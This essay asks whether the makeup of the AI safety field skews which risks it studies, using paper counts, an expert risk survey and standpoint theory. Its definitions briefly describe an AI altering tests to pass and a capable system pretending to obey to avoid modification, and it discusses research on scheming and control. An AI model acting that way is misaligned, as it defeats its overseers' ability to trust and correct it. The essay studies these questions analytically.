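# Does Who Works in AI Safety Bias Which AI Risks Get Studied?

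## The field, its members and the charge against it

AI safety is research that aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially highly capable ones, from causing serious harm. People in the field work at universities, non-profit organisations, government institutes and the companies that build the most advanced systems. Most are men, most live in North America or Europe, and many came to the subject through one of two small movements, effective altruism and the rationalist community. Effective altruists try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The rationalist community is a network around the internet forum LessWrong, where many early arguments about AI risk appeared. Critics inside and outside the field argue that different people looking at the same evidence would study different risks.

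### Safety, ethics and three terms

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They observe that many researchers would endorse this definition but work with a narrower one, centred on catastrophes from future systems. The narrower definition marginalises or excludes work on biased algorithms, breaches of privacy and the private concentration of power. A discipline's boundary affects who collaborates with whom and who speaks as an expert in public debate.

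Much of the work outside that narrower boundary is called AI ethics, which studies harms AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. AI ethics researchers mostly start from systems already in use, such as face-analysis software that makes more errors on some groups than on others. Safety researchers have mostly worked on dangers they expect to grow with AI's capabilities. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields. They found shared worries about opaque systems and weak governance, but classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. In the co-authorship network that Roytburg and Miller (2025) built for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

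Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. For example, a programming system that is rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests might learn to alter the tests. A much larger case is an AI takeover, the catastrophe that came up most often when McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*. In this scenario, someone builds a very capable system whose goals differ from its operator's, and the system may pretend to obey so that nobody modifies it.

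Power concentration means that a small group of people uses AI to gain or keep control over everyone else. For example, a president could stop depending on the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants by replacing them with AI systems loyal only to the president. Even a complete solution to misalignment would not remove this danger, because the AI systems would be doing exactly what their user wants.

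An alignment target is the values, instructions or people that an AI system is meant to follow. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad against her parents' wishes. The chatbot might help her plan the move if its developers chose the user's own preferences as the target, but it might start with her parents' wishes if they chose principles that give weight to family duty. Either answer would be aligned with its target. According to Roytburg and Miller, a main difference between the fields is that safety researchers tend to ask how to hold a system to an objective, while ethics researchers ask whose values and interests the objective represents.

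### Who the members are

Data on the field's members come from partial samples, and estimates of its size are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The staff figure for each organisation is a guess based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. One commenter noted that revisions had always raised past figures, and suspected that the current total was too low by 50 to 100%. Even so, the field is small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A few hundred newcomers could therefore change the field's membership within a year or two.

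The newest figures on gender concern such newcomers. MATS is a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with established researchers. According to MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, women made up 31% of applicants of known gender for summer 2026 (430 of 1,373) and 28% of those who passed the mentors' bar (30 of 107). Three cohorts earlier, they were 24% of applicants. Men passed at a slightly higher rate in 2026 (8.3% against 7.0%), but the difference is well within the margin of error, so most of the imbalance already exists among the people who apply. More than a third of applicants have no recorded gender, however, since MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 2,210 completed applications for the same cohort.

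The wider AI field is also mostly male. Among the AI researchers who answered the survey in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 85% were men and 10% were women. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) cites an estimate that women make up about 22% of the AI field as a whole. By these figures, the people now trying to enter AI safety are, if anything, less male than the wider field, though fellowship applicants are not directly comparable to established researchers.

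*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers, mostly attendees of one international conference, and found that 47% worked in North America and 44% in Europe. Of the 272 experts behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% were men, and 79% of those with a recorded region came from the same two continents. Ethics researchers have a similar make-up. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) covers language technology researchers, and of those whose keywords were bias, fairness or ethics, 48% worked in North America and 39% in Europe, and between 60 and 70% were men. Safety and ethics have very different agendas but nearly the same make-up by gender and region, so neither trait can by itself explain why one field studies takeover and the other discrimination. Both traits could still narrow what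 the two fields study between them.

Discipline and route of entry are more likely explanations for the difference. Bo and colleagues' sample held 32 technical researchers, 26 who study AI with the methods of social science, 25 in governance and 10 in philosophy and theory. These are not the field's true proportions, because they sought out under-represented areas. The technical researchers collaborated with other disciplines significantly less than the social scientists and governance researchers did. MATS, a fellowship that brings people into the field, reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in it. Fellowships of this kind get much of their money from a close-knit group of donors with ties to effective altruism, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and many prominent researchers say they joined because of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky,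 a founder of the rationalist community. (Transformer, an online publication about AI, discloses that its main funder belongs to that group.) Community surveys, such as the one of about 125 alignment researchers in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), add some detail on backgrounds.

### Three versions of the charge

In April 2026 Transformer published a current version of the complaint, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, "normies" being people outside the field's own circle. The article begins at a protest outside the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic, where the reporter counted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. It mainly argues that the field worked for years through closed-door meetings and long blog posts, and now lacks the political allies it would need to win legislation.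 The commentator Anton Leicht objects in the article that a popular movement would drop existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) in favour of whatever draws a crowd, and that popular measures are not necessarily good policy.

The article contains little direct evidence on whether the movement's researchers study the right things, which is a separate question from whether the movement can win votes. It does contain the charge, which this critic and others make in three versions that people often conflate.

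One version of the charge concerns which topics get studied. The Transformer reporter writes that the people who feel AI's effects most directly are the least represented in AI safety. They include graduates in a disordered job market, women humiliated by strangers with fake sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Their problems therefore rank below alignment and the governance of systems that do not exist yet. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro, argues more sharply that the field's scope determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. One reader replied to Transformer that extinction would hit everyone as hard as possible, so advice to put the most affected people at the centre gives no guidance. That defence works for extinction but not for risks that fall unevenly,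 such as power concentration, in which somebody ends up holding the power.

A subtler version of the charge is that researchers may pick the right topic but describe it in a partial way. Silva mentions a health algorithm, used in practice, that referred too few Black patients for care. Going by Roytburg and Miller's sketch of the two traditions, a safety researcher would look for an objective that the designers had specified badly, while an ethics researcher would look at the historical inequality that the system had absorbed and was repeating on a larger scale. Both descriptions can be true, but they lead to different remedies, a better objective in the first case and outside oversight or a say for patients in the second. Alex McCoy, a political organiser whom Transformer interviewed, similarly reframes the danger from advanced AI. Safety researchers see machines nobody can control, while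 McCoy sees executives who are "seeking to concentrate an incredible amount of power in their companies".

The third version of the charge is that people who share friends, funders and assumptions misjudge how likely or how grave a risk is. Transformer's article on insularity cites a group of researchers who compare work on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, whose authors read too much into their animals' behaviour. Papers that report scheming come mostly from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community that has argued that human-level or superhuman AI could arrive soon, and the group warns that researchers worried about AI may over-read signs of rogue behaviour. Insiders have made similar complaints. Excessive insularity and too little independent thought were among the mistakes McLean's interviewees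 named most often. In a single anonymous comment, a Transformer reader reports that newcomers who doubt the gloomiest forecasts are made to feel crazy, which might help the error persist. McLean's interviews also provide some evidence against the charge. At least seven of the 17 experts accepted the takeover story to some degree, at least two explicitly disagreed with it, and McLean met more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. However, all 17 took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously before the interviews began, so their disagreements cannot show that the shared starting point is sound.

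Each version of the charge calls for different evidence. Counting papers can test the claim about topics, but it is little help with the claim about framing and almost no help with the claim about seriousness, which would be better tested by comparing forecasts with events.

### What to measure the agenda against

Composition bias here means a difference between a field's agenda (the problems it studies and the share of effort each receives) and the agenda it would have if it had the same evidence but different members. Nobody can observe that second agenda, so critics compare the field's agenda with one they can observe.

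The field's priorities are usually compared with public opinion. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI. This gap doesn't show which side is mistaken, and most of the public has not studied the arguments. The poll also weakens the demographic explanation for the gap, because existential risk came last in every demographic group, among women and men alike, even though women were more than twice as concerned about AI overall. A field that recruited more women at random from the public would probably worry more about AI in general, but the poll gives no reason to think that women would rank existential risk differently from men. The field's members seem to differ from the public on this question because of whatever brought them into the field.

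AI ethics is also a poor basis for comparison, because its members closely resemble those of AI safety in region and gender. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose judging every effort to reduce harm on its merits, whichever field it belongs to. This is the right standard in principle, but applying it requires estimates of how probable and severe unprecedented events are, and many of those estimates come from the people whose judgement the critics distrust.

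Safety researchers can also have good reasons to neglect a problem. They might write little about discrimination in hiring because another field already studies it with better tools, or because their own training would add nothing. They might leave a grave problem alone because nobody has found a way to make progress on it. When a study's definitions assign topics to fields in advance, low counts of safety papers on a topic partly reflect those definitions. Silva assigns each paper in a large sample to exactly one class and places discrimination under ethics, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination will seldom be counted as safety. But division of labour doesn't justify neglect when each field leaves a problem to the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that important issues get lost in this way because they lie where the two fields meet.

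Nor would proof of composition bias settle which agenda is better. A different membership might have chosen worse.

### From members to agenda

If membership shapes the agenda, it does so through who enters the field, what they notice, how they frame it, and what funders and publishers then support. In the main research track of MATS's summer 2026 selection, research skills made up 50% of an applicant's score, technical execution (machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics) 35%, and soft skills 15%. Applicants whose experience lay far from the projects on offer kept only 60% of their research score. A labour lawyer from Nairobi who had represented content moderators, for example, would have scored 80 out of 100 even with perfect marks in every category. As a fellowship that pairs people with mentors, MATS has good reason to want a close match, and it runs separate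 tracks for policy and governance. Even so, the scoring favours people who resemble those already in the field.

If the lawyer gets into the field, she may notice harms to moderators that her colleagues have never encountered. She would then have to persuade them that these harms belong to AI safety. The reader who defended the focus on extinction, for example, dismissed unemployment as a governance problem rather than a safety one. She would then need funding and an audience. Coefficient Giving, the field's best-known funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong where many researchers publish, admits people who have won the trust of existing members.

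The chain can break at any of these points. If the lawyer joins and then works on whatever her funder prefers, the membership has changed without changing the agenda. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. If he is right, a more varied intake of junior researchers would have made little difference to it. The agenda can also influence who joins. Transformer's reporter suggests that women may be scarce in AI safety partly because the field gives near-term social and economic harms a low priority. Looking at the members and the agenda at a single point in time cannot show which came first.

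## Which risks the published research covers

Several teams have counted AI safety papers and found that most study how AI models behave and how to make them more reliable, while very few focus on a particular catastrophe or group of people. The claim that the field's membership skews its agenda depends on this pattern being real, but some of the pattern comes from how each team defined safety.

### Ten conferences over six years

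The most detailed count, by Silva and Oduro, draws on the main-track papers that ten conferences (four in machine learning, three in language processing and three on ethics) accepted between 2020 and 2025. Of these papers, 69,290 had a usable abstract. A language model sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation of narrower systems, or general machine learning. A second model from the same family, given longer instructions, then rechecked the 8,374 ethics and safety candidates. It discarded those that treated the concern as a side note, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, and coded these for topic, methods, and any mention of harm or race.

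The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. Three topics make up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (761 papers); red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses (422); and alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend (398).

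Only 28 papers in six years focused on the dangers that people in the field discuss most in public. Of these, 14 were about scheming and deception, and 11 were about testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build a weapon. Two were about control, meaning ways to stop a system from doing damage even if it is misaligned, and one was about biological risk.

Only about 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the safety papers, 94% rely on automated scores and about 1% include a study of human participants.

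Silva and Oduro checked these labels by running a model from another developer on samples of the papers. The two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety, 85% on whether it mentioned harm to people, and 85% on whether the concern was more than a side note. Most papers pass that last test, so chance alone would produce much of that agreement. One of the researchers then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original labels in 73%. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, though both could have made the same mistake. But errors of this size could not explain the difference between 28 papers and nearly 1,600.

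### How much the definition decides

Silva and Oduro's definition of safety is a bigger problem than the labelling. They define safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this narrow definition because AI companies use it in their safety policies. Their rules classify most work on social bias as ethics, which, as they acknowledge, is partly why race is nearly absent from the safety papers.

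To get round this, they also looked at the words each abstract used, however it was classified. Of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described the racial harm in safety vocabulary. Some of the others found that hate-speech filters or alignment training harm speakers of African American English. The researchers wrote this up as ethics even though a safety measure caused the harm. This is better evidence than the count of zero. The base rate is also low, since only 77 ethics papers, or 1.8%, name Black communities. At the same rate, about 40 safety papers would have done so.

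The 11% figure is less reliable because, under the coding rules, a mention of catastrophic risk alone does not count as harm to people. An abstract about stopping AI from killing everyone could therefore be among the 89% coded as mentioning no such harm.

The count of 28 papers is probably too low as well. Silva and Oduro counted each paper under one main topic, so a paper that used interpretability to catch a deceptive model might appear only under interpretability. They left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. They also left out the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which probably include many tests of dangerous capabilities.

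Papers on power concentration are even harder to find, because none of the 19 safety topics on Silva and Oduro's list covers it. Such papers would most likely be under "policy and governance", which has 21 papers, or "strategy and forecasting", which has 6. Even if all 27 were about power concentration, which is very unlikely, they would make up 1.2% of the safety papers. Others could be in the ethics class, under regulation. Silva and Oduro adapted their list from published research agendas, including one by Anthropic's alignment researchers, so the omission may have started in those agendas.

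Roytburg and Miller used a much wider definition of safety that includes general work on robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs change). They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model filter the matches. This left 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 with keywords from both lists. Silva and Oduro later found many of these papers among their own. Of the papers in both sets, they had classified 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27% of the safety papers as safety. They had classified most of the other safety papers as reliability or general machine learning.

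Co-authors are one way safety researchers could learn about a neglected risk. Roytburg and Miller studied collaborations in AI safety and ethics and found that most stay within one field. They also measured how many co-authorship steps separate two authors. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

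The separation is real but milder than the "schism" the paper describes. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record, though one keyword from the other list is enough for a record to count as mixed. The paper also emphasizes that 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields run through the top 1% of authors. With shuffled labels the figure is 52.9%, so the dependence on a few well-connected people is mostly a feature of the whole network.

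Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found a different mix of topics in *AI Safety for Everyone*. In November 2023 they searched two scholarly databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones. Screening left 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example image classifiers that fail when some of the training labels are wrong. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, includes the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

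The review concludes that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh adds that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers already fixing today's brittle systems. But the review's search terms included "robust", which would naturally return a lot of robustness research. The review also excluded papers not motivated by a need for safe algorithms, so an article on how a general might use AI to seize a country would probably have failed the screening. It left out most preprints and the online forums where the rationalist community publishes. The engineers it found may therefore have little to do with the community that critics have in mind.

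Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh partly filled this gap in their later comparison of safety and ethics research. They added papers, including preprints, from 35 safety labs and individual researchers, which brought the safety side to 1,780 papers up to July 2025. The safety papers were still mostly technical. Almost none used methods that involve the people a system affects, and they covered effects on workers and the environment much less than the ethics papers did. Leaving out preprints is therefore unlikely to be the main reason safety research looks so centred on models.

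A wider definition of AI safety also changes who counts as part of the field. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts as AI safety any research on making AI systems do their job with minimal side effects in real conditions (*How we define AI safety tools*). By that standard, ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at an American organisation, 21% of the world total. China has 6,772, or 12%, and its output grew by 365% over the period. The charge that a narrow Western group sets the agenda fits the narrowly defined field much better than this broad one.

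### What experts worry about

One way to judge which risks deserve more papers is to ask experts, since counting papers can't show this. The broadest recent survey of expert opinion is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 people in 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 people.

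The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, panellists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the period up to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy. These five risks came out as the most severe if governments and companies carry on as they are:

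| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The severity scores are so close that the order within the table means little. Misalignment is not among the five, but the panel gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, roughly the same as power centralization. All these numbers are the panel's beliefs and are probably too high. The researchers note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

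Each panellist also chose up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. An even spread of choices would have given each risk at most 12.5%. One panellist called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

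### From a gap to a bias

Nearly a quarter of the experts put power centralization among their three greatest worries, but the most detailed count of safety papers has no category for it. This mismatch would show that the field's members have a blind spot only if several other things were also true, and the evidence for those is uneven.

Panellists' concern about a risk can be compared with the number of papers on it only if both refer to the same risk. The Delphi definition of power centralization includes unequal benefits and rising inequality, so it is broader than power concentration. A panellist who feared that three companies would dominate the market could choose the same category as one who feared a coup. Economists who study AI monopolies would publish mostly outside these ten conferences, so a count of conference papers would miss most of that work.

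The panel's top worry suggests that the number of papers on a risk is not a fair measure of the attention it gets. The panel ranked weapons and cyberattacks first, yet Silva and Oduro found one paper on biological risk and 11 on dangerous capabilities. AI safety researchers are clearly aware of bioweapons, and Silva and Oduro observe that AI companies' safety policies converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A risk can be central to the field's thinking even if few conference papers cover it, perhaps because the work suits company reports better or because conferences reward other kinds of result. Power concentration could also be getting more attention than the papers show.

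The two lists are also hard to compare because Silva and Oduro's topics are mostly methods, while the Delphi list consists of dangers, and one method can address several dangers. If researchers learned to detect hidden goals inside a model, for example, they could use the technique both on a system that was scheming for itself and on one that was secretly loyal to its manufacturer. Counting a paper on that technique only as "misalignment research" would understate what the field has done about secret loyalty.

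The Delphi researchers did not ask how tractable each risk is, so their ranking cannot show where more research would help. They did ask the panel to estimate the chance of catastrophe a second time, assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The estimate fell from 18% to 11% for power centralization and from about 17% to 9% for misalignment. The panel evidently thought such measures could reduce the risk from power centralization, but it may have had in mind competition law or voting rules, which don't require new computer science research.

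Finally, the charge requires that membership be the cause. The Delphi study is evidence against the simplest version, that being male or Western stops people from seeing the risk of power centralization. Its panel was mostly male and Western, like the field, yet ranked that risk second among its worries. But the panel differed from the field in other ways. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities and only 4% at the companies building the most advanced AI, and 57% of the panel claimed expertise in failures of governance. Discipline and employer are therefore still possible explanations. So is timing, since the panel answered in late 2025, while the papers go back to 2020 and power concentration became a research topic late.

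The panel may also have gaps. Of the 211 panelists who gave a region, only two came from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. Five people are too few to show whether a panel drawn mainly from those regions would have ranked the risks in the same order.

The mix of topics at the big conferences doesn't match expert judgement about which dangers are worst, so it can't be defended as simply following that judgement. To show that the mismatch is due to who works in the field, one would have to compare researchers of different backgrounds who had similar employers, funding and places to publish, and see whether they chose different problems.

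## How social position affects which risks people notice

Standpoint epistemology is a family of theories about how people's place in society affects what they can know. The idea goes back to Hegel and Marx, who thought servants and workers could come to understand their subjection better than their masters did. Feminist scholars have developed it since the 1970s, mostly to study oppression rather than technology. If the theories hold for AI, researchers from a narrow range of backgrounds would fail to notice some risks.

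### Social location and standpoint

Standpoint theory starts from the claim that people's social position shapes what they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* gives the example of a building whose entrance has stairs but no ramp. A visitor who uses a wheelchair sees that the entrance is a problem, while another visitor walks in without noticing.

Standpoint theorists add that people near the bottom of a hierarchy often understand it better than people near the top. The political theorist Nancy Hartsock argued in 1983 that women's work, much of it unpaid care and housework, gave them a "privileged vantage point on male supremacy". The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described Black women as "outsiders within". Those who worked as servants in white homes, for example, saw the families up close but never belonged to them. People in such positions have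 more experience of oppression and a stronger motive to understand it, since they live with its effects. Under colonial rule, for instance, Māori people had to learn English to get by, while settlers did not need to learn the Māori language.

People have these advantages simply by living in a particular social location, but reaching a standpoint takes work. The philosopher Sandra Harding contrasted a standpoint with a perspective, which anyone can have by "opening one's eyes", and held that people reach a standpoint only through shared political struggle. For the philosopher Alison Wylie, a standpoint is a critical awareness of one's own social location and how it affects what one knows. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, compares the process to the training of a doctor or mechanic, since people gain a kind of expertise by meeting, comparing their experiences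 and working out the causes.

Critics of AI safety often mention content moderators in Nairobi. A moderator knows from her social position what it is like to watch violent videos all day. She and her colleagues would start to build a standpoint if they compared contracts, found out which company uses their work, and discovered why their complaints never reach it.

Toole concludes that only marginalised people, though not all of them, have the advantages of a marginalised location, but that anyone who does the work can reach the standpoint. *That's Above My Paygrade* (Tilton, 2024) defends the same conclusion against the popular view that members of dominant groups can never overcome serious ignorance about oppression they don't suffer. Tilton calls this view the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. It follows from two premises: that only marginalised people can achieve the relevant standpoint,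 and that people without it face severe limits on what they can know.

Tilton finds support for both premises in the literature. Collins, for instance, called Black women's angle of vision "unavailable to others". But Tilton rejects the first premise, arguing that men can achieve feminist standpoints and white people can achieve Black feminist ones. She thinks the opposite view gives people an excuse to stay ignorant. Her main example is the philosopher Kate Manne, who focused a book about misogyny on straight white women because she thought she would inevitably handle the rest badly.

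If Tilton is right, the people now working in AI safety could learn to see what they are missing. Who works in the field would still matter, because they would have to make an effort to learn what other people know from daily life, and they might never make that effort.

The philosopher Lidal Dror points out that oppressed people do not always understand their oppression, because they can absorb the ideology that justifies their treatment or have reasons not to look at it closely. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) accepts this and derives a practical rule from it. Someone who wants to learn about oppression should ask a member of the oppressed group if they know only which social group each possible informant belongs to. If they also know the informants' experiences, incentives and contacts, they should mostly go by those instead.

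By this rule, counting AI safety researchers by gender and continent is a crude way to measure which risks those researchers can notice. A Kenyan software engineer in London, for example, may know no more about content moderation than her British colleagues.

### Turning down free evidence

Kinney and Bright show in *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* that it can be rational for people who are averse to risk to turn down free evidence. Their result weakens an obvious objection to standpoint theory, which is that comfortable people can read about other people's problems, often for free. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that people should never turn down free evidence if they maximise expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

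They use a theory of risk by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Put an action's possible outcomes in order from the worst, v₁, to the best, vₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The action's risk-weighted expected value (REV) is:

REV = v₁ + R(p₂ + … + pₙ) × (v₂ − v₁) + R(p₃ + … + pₙ) × (v₃ − v₂) + … + R(pₙ) × (vₙ − vₙ₋₁)

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If R(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less, so a coin toss for $2 or nothing is worth 50 cents rather than a dollar.

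In Kinney and Bright's example, John, a white man, can buy a train ticket for $50 or borrow his roommate's pass. If an inspector looks closely at the pass, John pays a $250 fine. He thinks there is a 20% chance that inspectors favour white passengers. If they do, the chance of a close look is 10%, and otherwise it is 50%. Without further information, he would buy the ticket.

Now suppose John can find out for free whether the inspectors are biased. If they are, he will borrow the pass, and if not, he will buy a ticket. Finding out therefore has three possible results:

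| Result of finding out | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows the pass and pays the fine | −$250 | 0.02 |
| Buys a ticket | −$50 | 0.80 |
| Borrows the pass and travels free | $0 | 0.18 |

The expected value is −$45, so the information is worth $5 to a risk-neutral person. With R(p) = p², the value is −250 + 0.98² × 200 + 0.18² × 50, or −$56.30, so John would pay up to $6.30 to avoid finding out. He fears he will learn that the system favours him, act on it, and be unlucky. A passenger of colour who would buy a ticket whatever the answer has no such reason to avoid finding out.

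This result depends heavily on the numbers. Hui's *Risk, Rationality and (Information) Resistance* shows that someone slightly less cautious than John, with R(p) = p^1.1, would want the information. The formula implies that John avoids it only if the exponent is between about 1.3 and 2.1. If he is more cautious than that, he buys a ticket whatever he learns, so the information can't hurt him. Hui also shows that if John had only a 50% chance of ever facing the choice, he would want the information. Finding out would then be worth −36.6, compared with −37.5 for staying ignorant.

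Kinney and Bright present the model only as a possible explanation of why elites stay ignorant of their privilege. The model works only if elites overestimate the dangers they face, and Kinney and Bright knew of no study testing whether elites do this more than other people.

The model applies to information that would tempt someone into a gamble, so it probably explains little about AI safety's agenda. For example, a researcher at an AI company might prefer not to learn that the company rarely punishes people like her for dissent, because she might then speak out and lose her job anyway. Reports about content moderators in Nairobi don't tempt her into such a gamble. If she ignores them, lack of time or interest is a simpler explanation.

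### How a group can learn more by being ignored

People can also miss evidence because they don't listen to those who have it. *Those Who Know Better* (Wu, 2023) uses computer simulations to study what happens when one group ignores another.

In the simulations, a community tries to find out which of two options is better. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B could be slightly better or slightly worse, and in fact it is better. Each member starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In every round, members who are more than 50% confident try B and the rest try A. Everyone then shares their results and updates their confidence using Bayes' rule. For example, if B's success rate must be either 60% or 40%, a member who is 70% confident and sees one success becomes 78% confident. Nobody learns anything from trying A, so if everyone gives up on B, the community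 never discovers that B is better.

The members belong to two groups that differ only in whose results they learn from. The marginalised group learns from everyone's, while the dominant group learns only from its own. Wu ran the simulation 10,000 times for each combination of settings, with communities of 3 to 18 members.

The marginalised group found the right answer faster and more often than the dominant group. It also found the answer more often than a community in which everyone listened to everyone, except when the problem was very easy. The dominant group did worse than that open community, and so did the two groups taken together.

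The marginalised group benefits because the dominant group is slow to give up on B. In an open community, everyone sees a run of unlucky results from B at once, and they may all abandon it. Members of the dominant group see fewer results, so some of them keep trying B for longer. The marginalised group sees these later results and can change its mind about B.

Wu also tried a version in which people's contacts were mostly within their own group. The marginalised group still found the right answer more often, even when its members had fewer contacts than the dominant group's, but it no longer did so faster. In another version, the dominant group gave the marginalised group's results less weight instead of ignoring them. Both groups then found the right answer equally often, but the marginalised group found it sooner.

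The model applies only if the marginalised group has access to the dominant group's evidence. Kevin Zollman, who introduced this kind of model to the philosophy of science, made this point in a reply to Wu in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*. If a society keeps a group out of education, for example, the group may never see that evidence.

Both groups in the model also have the same two options, so it can't show that marginalised people would think of a risk nobody else had considered. It is more relevant to the criticism that AI safety's insiders misjudge how serious a risk is than to the criticism that they overlook whole topics.

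AI ethics researchers might be in the position of Wu's marginalised group if they read safety papers while safety researchers ignored theirs. The co-authorship data can't show whether this happens, because co-authorship is always mutual. AI companies may fit the model better. Wu notes that industrial scientists who use public research but withhold their own are in the same position as the marginalised group, so an AI company that reads everyone's papers and keeps its best results private could end up better informed than the academics and regulators who study it. In this model the advantage comes from the one-way flow of information, so a group can have it without being oppressed.

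### Experience of three kinds of AI risk

Standpoint theory is most convincing for harms that people have already suffered. A woman whose classmates have shared a fake sexual image of her knows how quickly it spread, how the platform handled her complaint and which remedies failed. A researcher who studied the problem without talking to anyone like her would probably miss some of this.

People can't always tell from their own experience that they have been harmed. If a health algorithm failed to refer a Black patient for care, that patient would have no way of knowing that it had referred an equally sick white patient. Discovering the disparity takes records of many patients and someone who can analyse them, though the patients might still be the first to suspect that something was wrong.

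The argument is weaker for power concentration, but still plausible. Nobody has seen a ruler replace an army with AI systems, but many people have lived under rulers who needed their army's cooperation. A former conscript or clerk in a dictatorship may know how officials delayed orders, who refused them, and how fear kept everyone else quiet. That knowledge would help them judge how much protection a society loses when machines take over those jobs. A researcher who grew up in a stable democracy might assume that the courts would step in before anyone had to refuse an order.

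Much of this knowledge is also available in memoirs, archives and political science, and if Tilton is right, outsiders can learn from it. Experience can also mislead, because someone who remembers tanks in the streets may watch for tanks, while a takeover that relied on AI might not need them. The mostly Western Delphi panel was worried about power centralization, but we can't tell from the regional figures how many members grew up under authoritarian governments, so we can't use the panel's answers to judge whether that experience makes a difference.

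No one has experienced a permanent loss of control over a highly capable AI system, so no social group has direct knowledge of it. The closest evidence comes from tests of current models, and many of the people who see the most of it work at the companies that build those models. The people best placed to notice this risk may therefore be well-paid insiders, who also have a financial interest in how the public sees it.

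Marginalised people might still be better at questioning some of the assumptions behind safety plans. Someone who has spent months trying to get an official to correct a computer's mistake about her benefits may doubt a plan that assumes a human will always be able to step in. Her doubt is a good reason to check the plan, but it is not evidence about how likely an AI takeover is.

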